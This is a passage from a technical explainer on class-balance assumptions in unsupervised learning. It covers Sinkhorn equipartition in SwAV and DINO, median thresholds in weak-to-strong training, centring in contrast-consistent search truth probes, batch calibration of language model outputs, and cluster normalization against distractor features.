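Σᵢ log(1 − pᵢ) + (the sum of sᵢ over the statements labelled "true").

The first part does not depend on the labels. If exactly N/2 statements must be labelled "true", the second part is largest when those are the N/2 highest-scoring ones. Hard equipartition therefore labels the top half of the batch "true" and the bottom half "false", with the cut-off at the median. In the example, the cut-off could lie anywhere between 1.5 and 2.

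The algorithm labels the third statement "false" even though this lowers the total log-probability by 1.5 units, because every other even split would lower it more. The absolute scores do not affect the split. If the log-odds were 9, 8, 7 and 6, the classifier would give all four statements a probability close to 1 of being true, but the rule would still label the last two "false".

Balancing adds the same constant to every statement's score, so it doesn't change their order or ranking measures such as AUROC. But training on the balanced labels can change both. The classifier learns to label the third statement "false" and, because its weights apply to every input, also lowers its scores for similar statements. If the third statement is true, the classifier has learned an error that began as a badly placed threshold.

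Soft labels do not always divide the statements evenly. Suppose the log-odds are 5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. With λ = 1, the balanced probabilities of "true" are about 0.99, 0.36, 0.34 and 0.32. They add up to 2, as equipartition requires, but only one statement is more likely true than false. Equipartition constrains the sum of the probabilities, so it fixes the number of statements labeled true only when the labels are nearly hard.

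### Balancing one batch at a time

Asano and colleagues compute labels for the entire dataset, which is impractical if the dataset is very large or training uses each image only once. In *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (2020), Caron, Misra and colleagues balance each batch separately, using a method called SwAV, short for "swapping assignments between views".

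SwAV turns each image into a vector of length 1 and compares it with a set of trainable vectors called prototypes, one for each cluster. An image's score for a cluster is the inner product of the image's vector and the cluster's prototype. SwAV makes two altered views of every image and computes a balanced list of cluster probabilities, called a code, for each view. The network is then trained to predict the code of one view from the vector of the other. Swapping the codes enforces consistency between the views, and balancing them prevents the network from giving every image the same code.

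The codes maximise the total score plus ε times the entropy of the table, so ε plays the role of 1/λ. Caron and colleagues found that a high ε generally leads to collapse, where all images have the same vector and their codes assign them equally to every prototype. Equal class totals allow this solution, just as high marginal entropy allows a classifier that returns 0.5 for every statement.

Hard codes are rounded to 0 or 1, so they cannot all be 0.5. Asano and colleagues use them as labels, and this works well when the algorithm sees the full dataset. With batches, however, Caron and colleagues got better results from soft codes. They suggest that rounding is too aggressive and makes the network converge quickly but to a worse solution.

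Three Sinkhorn iterations are enough for good performance in SwAV. Matching about 4,000 image vectors to 3,000 prototypes takes 35 milliseconds. Three iterations may not balance the classes exactly, and in the four-statement example they leave the total for "true" 2 per cent too high. An error of this size is acceptable when the only goal is to avoid collapse.

As with marginal entropy, a batch with far fewer images than clusters is too small to balance properly, so SwAV keeps a queue of 3,840 vectors from the last 15 batches and balances them together with the current batch. Only the current images' codes enter the loss. With batches of 256 and this queue, a simple classifier trained with labels on SwAV's features reached 74.3 per cent accuracy on ImageNet after 400 passes over the data. MoCo v2, which compares images directly instead of clustering them, reached 71.1 per cent after 800 passes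 and stored 65,536 vectors.

With large batches and longer training, SwAV reached 75.3 per cent, close to the 76.5 per cent of a network trained with labels throughout. But the balance constraint may not explain this result. Caron and colleagues made the same training improvements to DeepCluster, which uses K-means and no explicit constraint on cluster size, and it reached 75.2 per cent. This shows that strict equipartition is unnecessary for good features on ImageNet, where the true classes are nearly equal in size. Class sizes may still matter, since K-means tends to produce clusters of similar size.

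Equipartition is also less restrictive in SwAV than it is for yes/no questions because SwAV has many more clusters. If there are 3,000 clusters, a common kind of image can occupy ten of them and a rare kind only one, and every cluster can still be the same size. Later tasks use SwAV's features, so each cluster doesn't need to match a human category. A truth classifier has only two classes, so it can't spread a more common answer over several clusters.

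### From SwAV to DINO and back

DINO, a 2021 method from several of SwAV's developers, replaces the Sinkhorn step with a simpler step called centring. It trains one network on targets produced by another, the teacher. Before turning the teacher's scores into probabilities, DINO subtracts a running average of the score for each output. It also divides the scores by a small number, the temperature, which concentrates probability on the highest-scoring outputs. Centring stops one output from dominating but can make all outputs equally likely, which the low temperature counteracts.

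Like the Sinkhorn step, DINO's centring adds a constant to the scores for each class. Sinkhorn balancing adjusts the constants until the average probability of every class is 1/K, while centring makes the average score of every class zero. Applied to the four log-odds above, centring would subtract their mean, 1.375, and leave 1.625, 0.625, 0.125 and −2.375, so three statements would stay "true". Centring allows unequal classes when the scores are skewed, because it puts the cut-off at the mean instead of the median. But it doesn't measure the true proportions. With log-odds of 9, 1, 1 and 1, the mean is 3 and only the first statement would remain "true".

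DINOv2 (2023) returned to Sinkhorn balancing, again with three iterations, and DINOv3 (2025) kept it. *Self-supervised Pretraining of Visual Features in the Wild* (2021) applies SwAV's solver to uncurated images. *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition* (2026) describes the same balancing for speech recordings. In that setting, the queue starts only after several passes over the data and makes the assignments more stable.

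### A median threshold for language models

The rule that labels the top half of a batch positive also appears, under a different name, in research on supervising language models. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) ask in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* whether a weak model can supervise a much stronger one, as people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. They train a small language model on correct labels, let it label new examples, and train a larger model, the student, on those imperfect labels without access to the correct ones.

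A student that copies its supervisor also copies the supervisor's mistakes. To counter this, the training loss includes a second term, the auxiliary confidence loss, which reinforces the student's own verdicts:

L = (1 − α) CE(f, f_w) + α CE(f, f̂ₜ).

f is the student's probability for the positive class, f_w is the weak model's, and CE is the cross-entropy between the student's prediction and a target. The hardened prediction f̂ₜ is 1 if f is greater than a threshold t and 0 otherwise. During the first fifth of training, the weight α rises from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and from 0 to 0.5 for the others.

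Burns, Izmailov and colleagues set the threshold t separately for each batch, so that exactly half of the examples lie above it, rather than fixing it at 0.5. This is hard equipartition for two classes. In the four-statement example, the student gives the third statement a probability of 0.818. Suppose the weak model gives it 0.8. The loss is equivalent to training on a single target that mixes the weak label with the student's hardened prediction, which is 0 here because 0.818 is below the median. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the hardened prediction would be 1 and the target would be 0.95. The median threshold therefore trains the student to classify the statement as false, even though both models give it a probability of at least 0.8 of being true.

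Burns, Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that the balancing builds a prior over the labels into training, and that it is practical only for classification with few classes. They add in a footnote that the choice of one half reflects the class proportions, and that with unbalanced data or more than two classes, the proportions should be computed from the weak model's predictions. If the weak model labelled 30 per cent of examples positive, the student's top 30 per cent would count as positive. This replaces the assumption of equal classes with the assumption that the weak model predicts the class proportions correctly, even if it misclassifies many individual examples.

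Their own data did not require such an adjustment, because each class made up about half of every dataset. They converted 22 language datasets to two-class tasks and randomly removed examples from the larger class wherever it made up more than 55 per cent. They also balanced the test sets.

An even split was not right for every batch. The student trained on 32 examples at a time, and a random batch of that size from a large balanced dataset contains exactly 16 positive examples only 14 per cent of the time. On average the number is off by 2.2, so even a student that ranked all examples perfectly would receive wrong hardened verdicts for about 7 per cent of them. This share is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the batch size, and falls to 0.6 per cent for a batch of 4,096. The weak labels in the other part of the loss can offset some of these errors.

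Burns, Izmailov and colleagues measure success by how much the student closes the accuracy gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels. For the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training on the weak labels.

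Little of this gain seems to come from the balancing. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues found that balancing had a small or neutral effect for most pairs of models and most datasets, though it made a significant difference in a few settings. This may be because the weak labels already prevent collapse. A student that labelled every example positive would disagree with roughly half of the weak labels, and the first term of the loss would penalise it heavily.

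Two related losses, which push each probability away from 0.5 without a batch threshold, gave poor results on highly unbalanced data and when used without the rebalancing, which is consistent with the collapse under entropy minimisation described earlier. Another variant used the product of the weak and strong models' probabilities as its target. It needed no comparison between examples in a batch and improved on plain training in two tasks, but by less than the main loss.

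Later work has reused the confidence loss, with smaller gains. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a modest improvement when small GPT-2 models supervise larger ones in judging which of two responses is less harmful.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the one-half rule but explains the threshold differently, as a filter that lets only sufficiently confident predictions become hard labels. In the original formula, however, predictions below the threshold also become hard labels, with the value 0. An example that the student gives a 0.8 probability of being positive can still be labeled 0 if it falls below the median of its batch. Describing the threshold as a filter hides the assumption that half of the examples are positive.

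Xu and colleagues compared the confidence loss with four other losses on two sets of preference data, using six pairs of models on each. It beat ordinary cross-entropy in seven of the twelve comparisons, with differences from −0.4 to +1.7 percentage points, and was never the best of the five. All their datasets had balanced classes, so the rule's assumption was again correct for the data as a whole. The results therefore do not measure how much the rule would reduce accuracy on unbalanced data.

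## How does normalizing activations balance a truth probe?

A median threshold balances a classifier by moving the cut-off on its outputs. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the truth-probe method of Burns and colleagues, instead balances the probe by adjusting its inputs. These inputs are activations, the numbers that a language model computes internally while it reads a text. Burns and colleagues subtract a mean from the activations so that the probe can't just detect whether a text ends in "yes" or "no". This also removes any average lean towards either answer.

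### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS takes a list of yes/no questions without their answers and turns each question qᵢ into a contrast pair: xᵢ⁺, the question followed by "yes", and xᵢ⁻, the same question followed by "no". The language model reads both texts, and CCS records its activations φ(xᵢ⁺) and φ(xᵢ⁻), usually at the last word of each text. The language model itself does not change. The probe is a linear classifier,

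p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b),

where φ̃(x) is the activation after the subtraction, θ is a list of weights, b is an offset and σ is the logistic function. The output p(x) is the probability that the text x is true. Training minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

consistency loss = [p(xᵢ⁺) − (1 − p(xᵢ⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{p(xᵢ⁺), p(xᵢ⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the confidence loss is zero if at least one of them is 0. The table shows why CCS needs both losses.

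| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After training, p(xᵢ⁺) and 1 − p(xᵢ⁻) are two estimates of the probability that the answer is "yes". They may differ slightly, so CCS averages them:

p̃(qᵢ) = ½[p(xᵢ⁺) + 1 − p(xᵢ⁻)].

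For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the average is 0.85, and the probe answers "yes" because this is above 0.5.

The losses don't determine the sign of the probe, because a probe that gives every true text the probability 0 and every false text the probability 1 has the same loss as a perfect probe. CCS therefore sorts the questions into two groups without establishing which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues try both readings on each test set and report the higher accuracy, which requires the test labels. They also describe a way to identify the groups without labels in principle. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one is true and the other false, so the statement that joins them with "and" must be false. Whichever group the probe puts the joint statement in is the false one.

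Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets and six language models. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the datasets. CCS had a mean accuracy of 71.2 per cent, compared with 62.8 per cent for picking the answer to which the language model assigned the higher probability and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels.

### A probe that reads only the appended answer

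A probe can answer "yes" to every question just by detecting which answer was appended. This is the constant solution for contrast pairs described earlier, and both of its losses are zero.

This probe is also easy to find. One text in each pair ends in "yes" and the other in "no", and one is true and the other false. Before normalization, the activations of the "yes" and "no" texts form two separate clusters, which a linear probe can tell apart regardless of which texts are true.

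Burns and colleagues remove the gap between the clusters by dataset-wide normalization. If μ⁺ is the mean activation of all the "yes" texts and μ⁻ that of all the "no" texts, then

φ̃(xᵢ⁺) = φ(xᵢ⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(xᵢ⁻) = φ(xᵢ⁻) − μ⁻.

Both clusters now have their centre at zero. Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, but report that the method works without this step.

To see what the subtraction does, suppose the correct answer is "yes" for eight of ten questions. One feature of the activations is 3 when the appended answer is "yes" and −3 when it is "no". Another feature is 1 when the text is true and −1 when it is false.

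| Text | Appended answer, before | Appended answer, after | Truth, before | Truth, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" text, correct answer "yes" (8) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| "Yes" text, correct answer "no" (2) | 3 | 0 | −1 | −1.6 |
| "No" text, correct answer "yes" (8) | −3 | 0 | −1 | −0.4 |
| "No" text, correct answer "no" (2) | −3 | 0 | 1 | 1.6 |

Subtracting the mean removes the feature that records the appended answer. In a real model, it leaves behind whatever "yes" adds to some texts but not to others. Cluster normalization targets this remainder by doing the same subtraction within groups of similar pairs. Subtracting the mean also changes the truth feature. Most of the "yes" texts are true, so their mean truth value is 0.6, and the subtraction removes this 0.6 too.

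### Why centring is a balance constraint

For any weights θ, the average of θ·φ̃(xᵢ⁺) over the dataset is the dot product of θ and the mean of the centred activations, which is zero. The positive completions therefore have a mean score of zero whatever the base rate, and so do the negative completions.

The offset b can't restore the lost lean in a perfectly consistent probe, because consistency forces b to zero. If p(xᵢ⁺) and p(xᵢ⁻) add up to 1, the log-odds of the two texts are equal and opposite. Over the dataset, the log-odds of the "yes" texts average b, and so do those of the "no" texts. Since these averages must also be opposite, b = −b, so b is zero.

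Even in an imperfectly consistent probe, b has no influence on the verdicts. The average p̃(qᵢ) exceeds 0.5 exactly when p(xᵢ⁺) exceeds p(xᵢ⁻), and b raises or lowers both log-odds by the same amount. The verdict is "yes" if

θ·[φ̃(xᵢ⁺) − φ̃(xᵢ⁻)] > 0.

The left side has mean zero over the dataset. Unless it is zero for every question, some questions fall on each side of the cut-off, so the probe can't give every question the same answer.

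Like DINO's centring, this constraint puts the cut-off at the mean score but does not fix the number of "yes" verdicts. In the example, the probe can still answer all ten questions correctly, with eight small positive scores and two large negative ones. The centred truth values of the positive completions are 2(1 − π) and −2π. If π is one half, the two groups are equally far from the cut-off. At π = 0.8, the "no" questions are four times as far from it as the "yes" questions, and a little noise can push some "yes" questions across it. If all the answers were "yes", truth would coincide with the appended answer, and the subtraction would remove both.

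Burns and colleagues avoided this difficulty by balancing the labels before training. They drew 1,000 examples from each dataset, or 500 from the smallest, and used 60 per cent for training and the rest for testing. In the two news and encyclopaedia datasets, where the question is which of two topics fits a text, they also randomized whether the correct topic came first or second. All the reported accuracies therefore come from data where centring at one half is correct.

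Burns and colleagues also tested the probes on datasets not used for training. A probe trained on Amazon reviews reached an average accuracy of 71.8 per cent across the datasets. They conclude that CCS does not merely learn which label is more common in its training data. They normalized each new dataset separately. The weights stay the same, but the cut-off comes from the mean of the new data, so the assumption about π applies to each new dataset as well.

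### Principal components and the variance of differences

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which data vary most. Burns and colleagues applied it to the differences φ̃(xᵢ⁺) − φ̃(xᵢ⁻), projected each difference onto the first direction, and answered "yes" to every question whose projection fell on one side of zero. This probe reached 70.1 per cent accuracy, only 1.1 points less than CCS, and it beat CCS on one model, RoBERTa (65.7 against 62.1).

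The two methods give similar results because the variance of the differences already contains both aims of CCS. Write u for the centred score of a positive completion in some direction and v for the score of its negative partner. Both have mean zero, so

Var(u − v) = E[u²] + E[v²] − 2E[uv],

where E is the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when scores lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term is large when the two scores in a pair have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, credit EleutherAI's work on VINC-S with this decomposition.

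The table works it out for two questions, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no".

| Feature | Scores (u, v) of the two pairs | Confidence part | Consistency part | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Topic of the question | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Appended answer, after centring | (0, 0) and (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The topic of a question is the same in both completions, so it cancels in the difference however strongly it shapes the activations. Truth is one of the few features that reverse within a pair, and on balanced data it can account for much of the remaining variance. Most of the accuracy thus seems to come from the contrast pairs and the centring, and little from CCS's particular losses. An analysis of variance also needs no separate normalization, since variance measures distance from the mean and so ignores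 any constant difference between "yes" and "no" texts. The definition of variance therefore includes the same assumption about π.

### What the confidence loss contributes

The confidence loss was meant to exclude a probe that returns 0.5 for everything. Schouten and Bloem tested whether this is its only role by training probes with one loss at a time on activations from Llama-2-7b, each from 30 random starting points. They used a symmetric version of the confidence loss, which also rewards a probability of 1. The table gives mean accuracies in per cent.

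| Dataset | Both losses | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of numbers | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 |
| Cities and their countries | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 |
| IMDB film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 |

Removing the consistency loss lowered accuracy by at most 6 points, while removing the confidence loss lowered it by 26 to 35. Schouten and Bloem then blocked the 0.5 solution by fixing the length of θ, so that the weights could not shrink to zero, and by confining the probe to directions in which the training activations vary. With these constraints but no confidence loss, accuracy remained between 58 and 74 per cent.

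The explanation is salience, the share of the variance that a feature accounts for. Along a direction in which activations hardly vary, all scores are close to zero and all probabilities are close to 0.5. The two probabilities of a pair then add up to almost 1, so the consistency loss is low whatever the direction encodes. The confidence loss pushes θ towards directions with large scores. On the film reviews, probes trained on the confidence loss alone had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the first principal component of the activations (1 would mean the same direction).

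But high variance is only a rough guide to truth, so Schouten and Bloem look for a direction in which the scores of a pair cancel unusually well relative to their size. One version of their method compares the sum of (u + v)² over all pairs with the sum of u² + v². The difference is 2Σuv, so minimising it maximises the consistency part of the variance above and drops the confidence part. A direction without variance can score well on the consistency loss but not on this difference, because uv is then close to zero.

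If the rows of the tables X⁺ and X⁻ hold the centred activations of the positive and negative completions, the best direction n of length 1 solves the equation

(X⁺ᵀX⁻ + X⁻ᵀX⁺) n = λn

with the lowest possible λ. A direction that satisfies such an equation is an eigenvector, and λ is its eigenvalue. Standard algorithms compute all the eigenvectors directly, without a random starting point. A second version divides the two sums instead of subtracting them. The ratio is 0 if the scores in every pair are exactly opposite, 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they are identical. Both versions start from centred activations, so neither changes the assumption about class proportions.

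The next table compares the methods at the full stop after the answer, in per cent. The eigenproblem column is for the first version.

| Dataset | CCS, median (lowest to highest of 30 runs) | First principal component | Eigenproblem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of numbers | 92 (92–92) | 56 | 93 |
| Cities and their countries | 98 (98–99) | 51 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 (92–93) | 53 | 93 |
| IMDB film reviews | 88 (87–89) | 87 | 89 |
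| ent_bank | 93 (48–94) | 86 | 89 |
| SNLI | 85 (81–93) | 81 | 87 |
| COPA | 47 (47–52) | 49 | 48 |
| RTE | 57 (45–68) | 58 | 58 |

On three datasets, the first principal component does little better than chance, while CCS exceeds 90 per cent accuracy. Later components captured the truth direction on these datasets. The second reached 97 per cent on the cities and 92 per cent on the Amazon reviews, and the fourth reached 94 per cent on the comparisons. Burns and colleagues found that CCS and principal components performed almost equally well, but that result is an average, and it depends on the model and on where in the text one reads the activations.

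CCS was unreliable on the last four datasets in the table, which test whether one sentence follows from another or which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect. When Schouten and Bloem read the activations at the answer itself, accuracy averaged 71 per cent on SNLI (with a standard deviation of 14 points between runs), 79 per cent on ent_bank (standard deviation 10), 59 per cent on COPA and 54 per cent on RTE. One cannot tell from the losses alone which run has found truth.

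The eigenvalues may explain why four of the datasets are unreliable. If truth is the only feature that reverses within each pair, one eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest, as it is for the Amazon reviews. On the four unreliable datasets the values are closer together, which suggests that the pairs differ in several ways at once. In COPA, a set of questions about everyday causes and effects, the direction with the largest eigenvalue tracked whether an event is pleasant. It separated "His guests went hungry" from "His guests were gracious", regardless of which was the more plausible result of serving dinner. The second direction predicted the correct answer 70 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the best CCS run. Identifying which direction to use still required inspecting examples and comparing them with the labels.

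### The same correction on a model's outputs

Centring also works on a language model's answers, without access to its activations. When a prompt asks a model to classify a text, the wording of the prompt, the label words and the order of any examples can all make one label more likely whatever the text. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, estimate this bias from the average prediction over a batch of M unlabelled texts. If sₖ(x) is the log-probability of label k for text x, the corrected prediction is the label with the highest value of

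sₖ(xᵢ) − (1/M) Σⱼ sₖ(xⱼ).

*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that, with two labels, this amounts to subtracting the batch mean from the log-odds and labeling each text by the sign of the result. The cut-off is again the mean, so a text's label can change if the other texts in the batch change.

Batch calibration treats a batch's entire average log-odds as bias. Suppose an unbiased model gives a log-odds of 2 to every positive text and −2 to every negative one. If 80 per cent of the texts in a batch are positive, batch calibration subtracts the mean of 1.2 although the model had no bias. The correction is right if an unbiased model would have an average log-odds of zero, which happens here only when the classes are equally common. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023), which describes a related correction, names the assumption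 of equal class proportions as its main limitation.

Prior matching lets the user choose the target class proportions and reweights the labels until their average predicted shares match them. *OTTER* (2024) describes using it with an estimate of the true proportions. In *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers* (2023), its accuracy was often within 1 per cent of that of the best threshold found using labelled data.

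Burns and colleagues applied a stricter version of this correction to the baseline they compared with CCS. They shifted the language model's cut-off until exactly half of its answers were positive, which raised its mean accuracy from 62.8 to 67.2 per cent. Their data were balanced, so the assumption of an even split was correct and helped both the probe and the baseline. CCS beat the corrected baseline by 4 points, about half its lead over the uncorrected one.

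Zhou and colleagues tested batch calibration on 13 language tasks with Google's PaLM 2 models. With one worked example per class in the prompt, it raised average accuracy from 66.2 to 74.4 per cent for the small model and from 75.2 to 81.1 for the large one. About ten unlabelled texts were enough to estimate the bias well. Without worked examples, the small model gained only 1.1 points on average and lost accuracy on several tasks. Its accuracy fell from 69.1 to 65.0 per cent on MRPC and from 60.2 to 56.2 on QQP, where the task is to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. On CB, a three-class inference task with only 56 test examples, it fell from 85.7 to 67.9.

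Unequal classes could produce such losses, but so could other errors in the estimated bias. Zhou and colleagues list each test set's size and number of classes but omit the class proportions. In their robustness tests, they vary the worked examples, prompt wording, label words and batch size, but not the class proportions.

Another hint comes from a variant of the method that multiplies the subtracted average by a strength γ, where 0 means no correction and 1 means the full correction. The variant chooses γ using 128 labelled examples per class, so it is no longer label-free. Average accuracy rose by only one point, from 74.3 to 75.3 per cent, but CB gained 8.9 points, MRPC 5.7 and QQP 2.0. These three tasks, which suffered most without worked examples, were also among those where the full correction fell furthest short of the tuned one.

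Later tests do not settle the matter. Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriCalRAG*, asked language models to detect faults in computer logs. Half of the log excerpts contained a fault, so an even split was the right target, but batch calibration did not consistently bring the share of "fault" verdicts closer to it. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* counts a biased model as repaired once between 20 and 80 per cent of its answers are positive. A perfect classifier would fail that criterion on a batch with one positive text in a hundred.

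## What does normalizing within clusters change?

Dataset-wide normalization does not remove effects of the appended answer that vary between questions. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) therefore groups similar questions into clusters and normalizes each cluster separately. It responds to experiments in which truth probes had learned to detect random words or a fictional character's opinion.

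### Probes that learn the wrong feature

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) ran those experiments in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They added a distracting feature to the prompts and checked whether label-free probes predicted the correct answer or the distractor. Their main tests used film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. Each contrast pair contained the same review twice, once followed by the claim that its sentiment is "positive" and once by the claim that it is "negative". The two classes were equally common, and they ran each type of probe 50 times with different random seeds.

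In one experiment, a random half of the prompts ended with the word "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". CCS, the principal-component probe and K-means clustering all predicted the sentiment well without these words, but the accuracy of each fell to 50 per cent when they were added. The principal-component probe and K-means separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts instead. CCS results varied between runs, but in a substantial number of runs it identified the word with 100 per cent accuracy.

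A balance constraint can't prevent this failure. Half of the prompts contain "Banana", so a probe that detects the word splits its answers evenly and satisfies the constraint. The even split also makes the word as salient as possible, because a feature has the most variance when it divides the data evenly.

The CCS losses don't favour truth either. For any yes/no property h of a question (1 if the question has the property, 0 if not), a probe that gives the positive completion probability h and the negative completion probability 1 − h is perfectly consistent and fully confident, so both losses are zero. Farquhar and colleagues prove this for every such property, including whether the prompt ends in "Banana". The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can represent every property. The property it learns depends on the activations and the training procedure.

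A second experiment used a more realistic distractor. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews with whom everyone agrees, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough to mislead probes on Chinchilla. On T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, a similarly clear effect required several repetitions. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only detect whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the text match, rather than represent Alice's opinion as such.

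In a third experiment, the prompt never gave Alice's opinion on the question being asked. The task was to choose the topic of a short text, and in the worked examples Alice gave the wrong answer whenever the text was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. On those, almost half of the CCS runs predicted the answer Alice would give, while accuracy on other topics stayed fairly high. The principal-component probe and K-means still answered most of the company questions correctly.

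### How a shared word survives the subtraction

Both completions in a pair end in the same random word, so the word itself cancels when a probe compares them, but a combination of the word and the appended answer can remain.

Let a be 1 for a positive completion and −1 for a negative one, and let w be 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". Suppose the language model also represents the exclusive or (XOR) of a and w as the product aw, which is 1 if a and w are equal and −1 if they differ. The table gives the scores of the positive and negative completions in each pair, then their difference.

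| Feature | "Banana" pair | Difference | "Shed" pair | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appended answer, a | (1, −1) | 2 | (1, −1) | 2 |
| Random word, w | (1, 1) | 0 | (−1, −1) | 0 |
| Combination, aw | (1, −1) | 2 | (−1, 1) | −2 |

Dataset-wide normalization removes the appended answer, which differs by 2 between the completions in every pair. It leaves the combination unchanged, because the difference is 2 in some pairs and −2 in others, and these average to zero when the two words are equally common. A probe based on the combination gives the two completions opposite scores, as CCS requires, but its prediction for a question depends only on the random word.

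Truth has the same structure. If y is 1 when the correct answer is "positive" and −1 when it is "negative", a completion is true exactly when a and y are equal, so the truth feature is the product ay. A method that removed all such products would also remove truth.

A model that represents a and w along two directions doesn't automatically represent aw. On a plot of a against w, the two cases in which they match lie at opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates them from the other two, so the model needs a further direction to represent aw. That direction would be useful in the experiment with Alice, where aw records whether the appended answer agrees with her opinion. It has no obvious use with "Banana" and "Shed". Rohin Shah, one of Farquhar's co-authors, claimed that language models represent such combinations anyway. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary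 features*, Marks (2024) reports having thought this claim absurd and run experiments to disprove it, but found that Shah was right.

### Normalizing each cluster separately

Laurito and colleagues assume that models represent these combinations, and remove the ones that involve a distractor before training the probe. Their method has four steps:

1. For each contrast pair, average the activations of the two completions: mᵢ = ½[φ(xᵢ⁺) + φ(xᵢ⁻)].
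2. Group these averages with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions in the data and doesn't need to know the number of clusters in advance.
3. In each cluster c, subtract the mean of the positive completions from every positive completion and divide by their standard deviation: φ̃(xᵢ⁺) = [φ(xᵢ⁺) − μ꜀⁺] / σ꜀⁺. Do the same for the negative completions.
4. Train CCS or the principal-component probe on the normalized activations from all clusters together.

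If the second step puts the "Banana" pairs in one cluster and the "Shed" pairs in another, the difference in the combination aw is 2 for every pair in the first cluster and −2 for every pair in the second. Subtracting the cluster means therefore removes aw completely.

The clustering uses each pair's average activation to preserve the truth signal. The features a, aw and ay have opposite values in the two completions of a pair, so they cancel in the average and only shared features such as w remain. Schouten and Bloem likewise represent what the completions share by the sum of their activations. Clustering the individual activations could separate true completions from false ones, and the subtraction would then remove the truth signal.

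This protection is incomplete because averaging cancels the truth of the completions (ay) but not the correct answer to the question (y). Both completions contain the same film review, for example, so their average may still encode its sentiment. If the clusters followed sentiment, all questions in a cluster would have the same correct answer, and normalization would remove truth just as it removes the random word. Laurito and colleagues list a related assumption, that the averages contain no information about knowledge, as a possible limitation. They say it seems to hold in practice but may need further investigation.

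### Results

Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiments on smaller models, mainly Mistral-7B. In each experiment they fitted 50 probes, training on 70 per cent of the data and testing on the rest. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent and includes a probe trained on labels as an upper bound.

| Experiment | Probe | Dataset-wide normalization | Cluster normalization | Trained with labels |
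|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random words | Principal component | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's stated opinion | Principal component | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| Plain prompt | CCS | 66 | 65 | 81 |
| Plain prompt | Principal component | 66 | 66 | 81 |
| "Professor" prompt | CCS | 76 | 76 | 81 |
| "Professor" prompt | Principal component | 79 | 79 | 81 |

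With random words, cluster normalization closed 59 per cent of the gap to the labelled probe for CCS and 70 per cent for the principal-component probe. Results on five other models were usually similar.

The gain with Alice's opinion is harder to interpret. Laurito and colleagues attribute it to removing her opinion from the activations. But they report that, on Mistral-7B with dataset-wide normalization, only a few CCS probes had followed her opinion, while most had predicted the sentiment with near-chance accuracy. Removing a feature that few probes used doesn't obviously explain a gain of 21 points. The principal-component probe gained only one point. On another model, Phi-2, cluster normalization made the probes worse.

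The last four rows of the table show how prompt wording affects results on CommonClaim, a set of true and false claims that includes many common misconceptions. Farquhar and colleagues found that label-free probes on Chinchilla became more accurate when the prompt described a careful professor who takes questions literally and avoids myths. Probes on Mistral-7B also did better with this prompt, but cluster normalization made almost no difference with or without it. Every question in each condition has the same instructions, so the clustering has no groups of questions to separate. Laurito and colleagues conclude that their method can't distinguish a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

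Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the experiment in which Alice avoids naming companies. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes were accurate even with dataset-wide normalization, and the principal-component probe answered all the company questions correctly. The experiment therefore could not show whether cluster normalization helps. Alice's bias did affect the model's own answers, reducing its accuracy on company questions from 96 to 39 per cent when the worked examples showed the bias. The researchers suspect that the bias is less salient in Mistral-7B than in Chinchilla, which is ten times as large.

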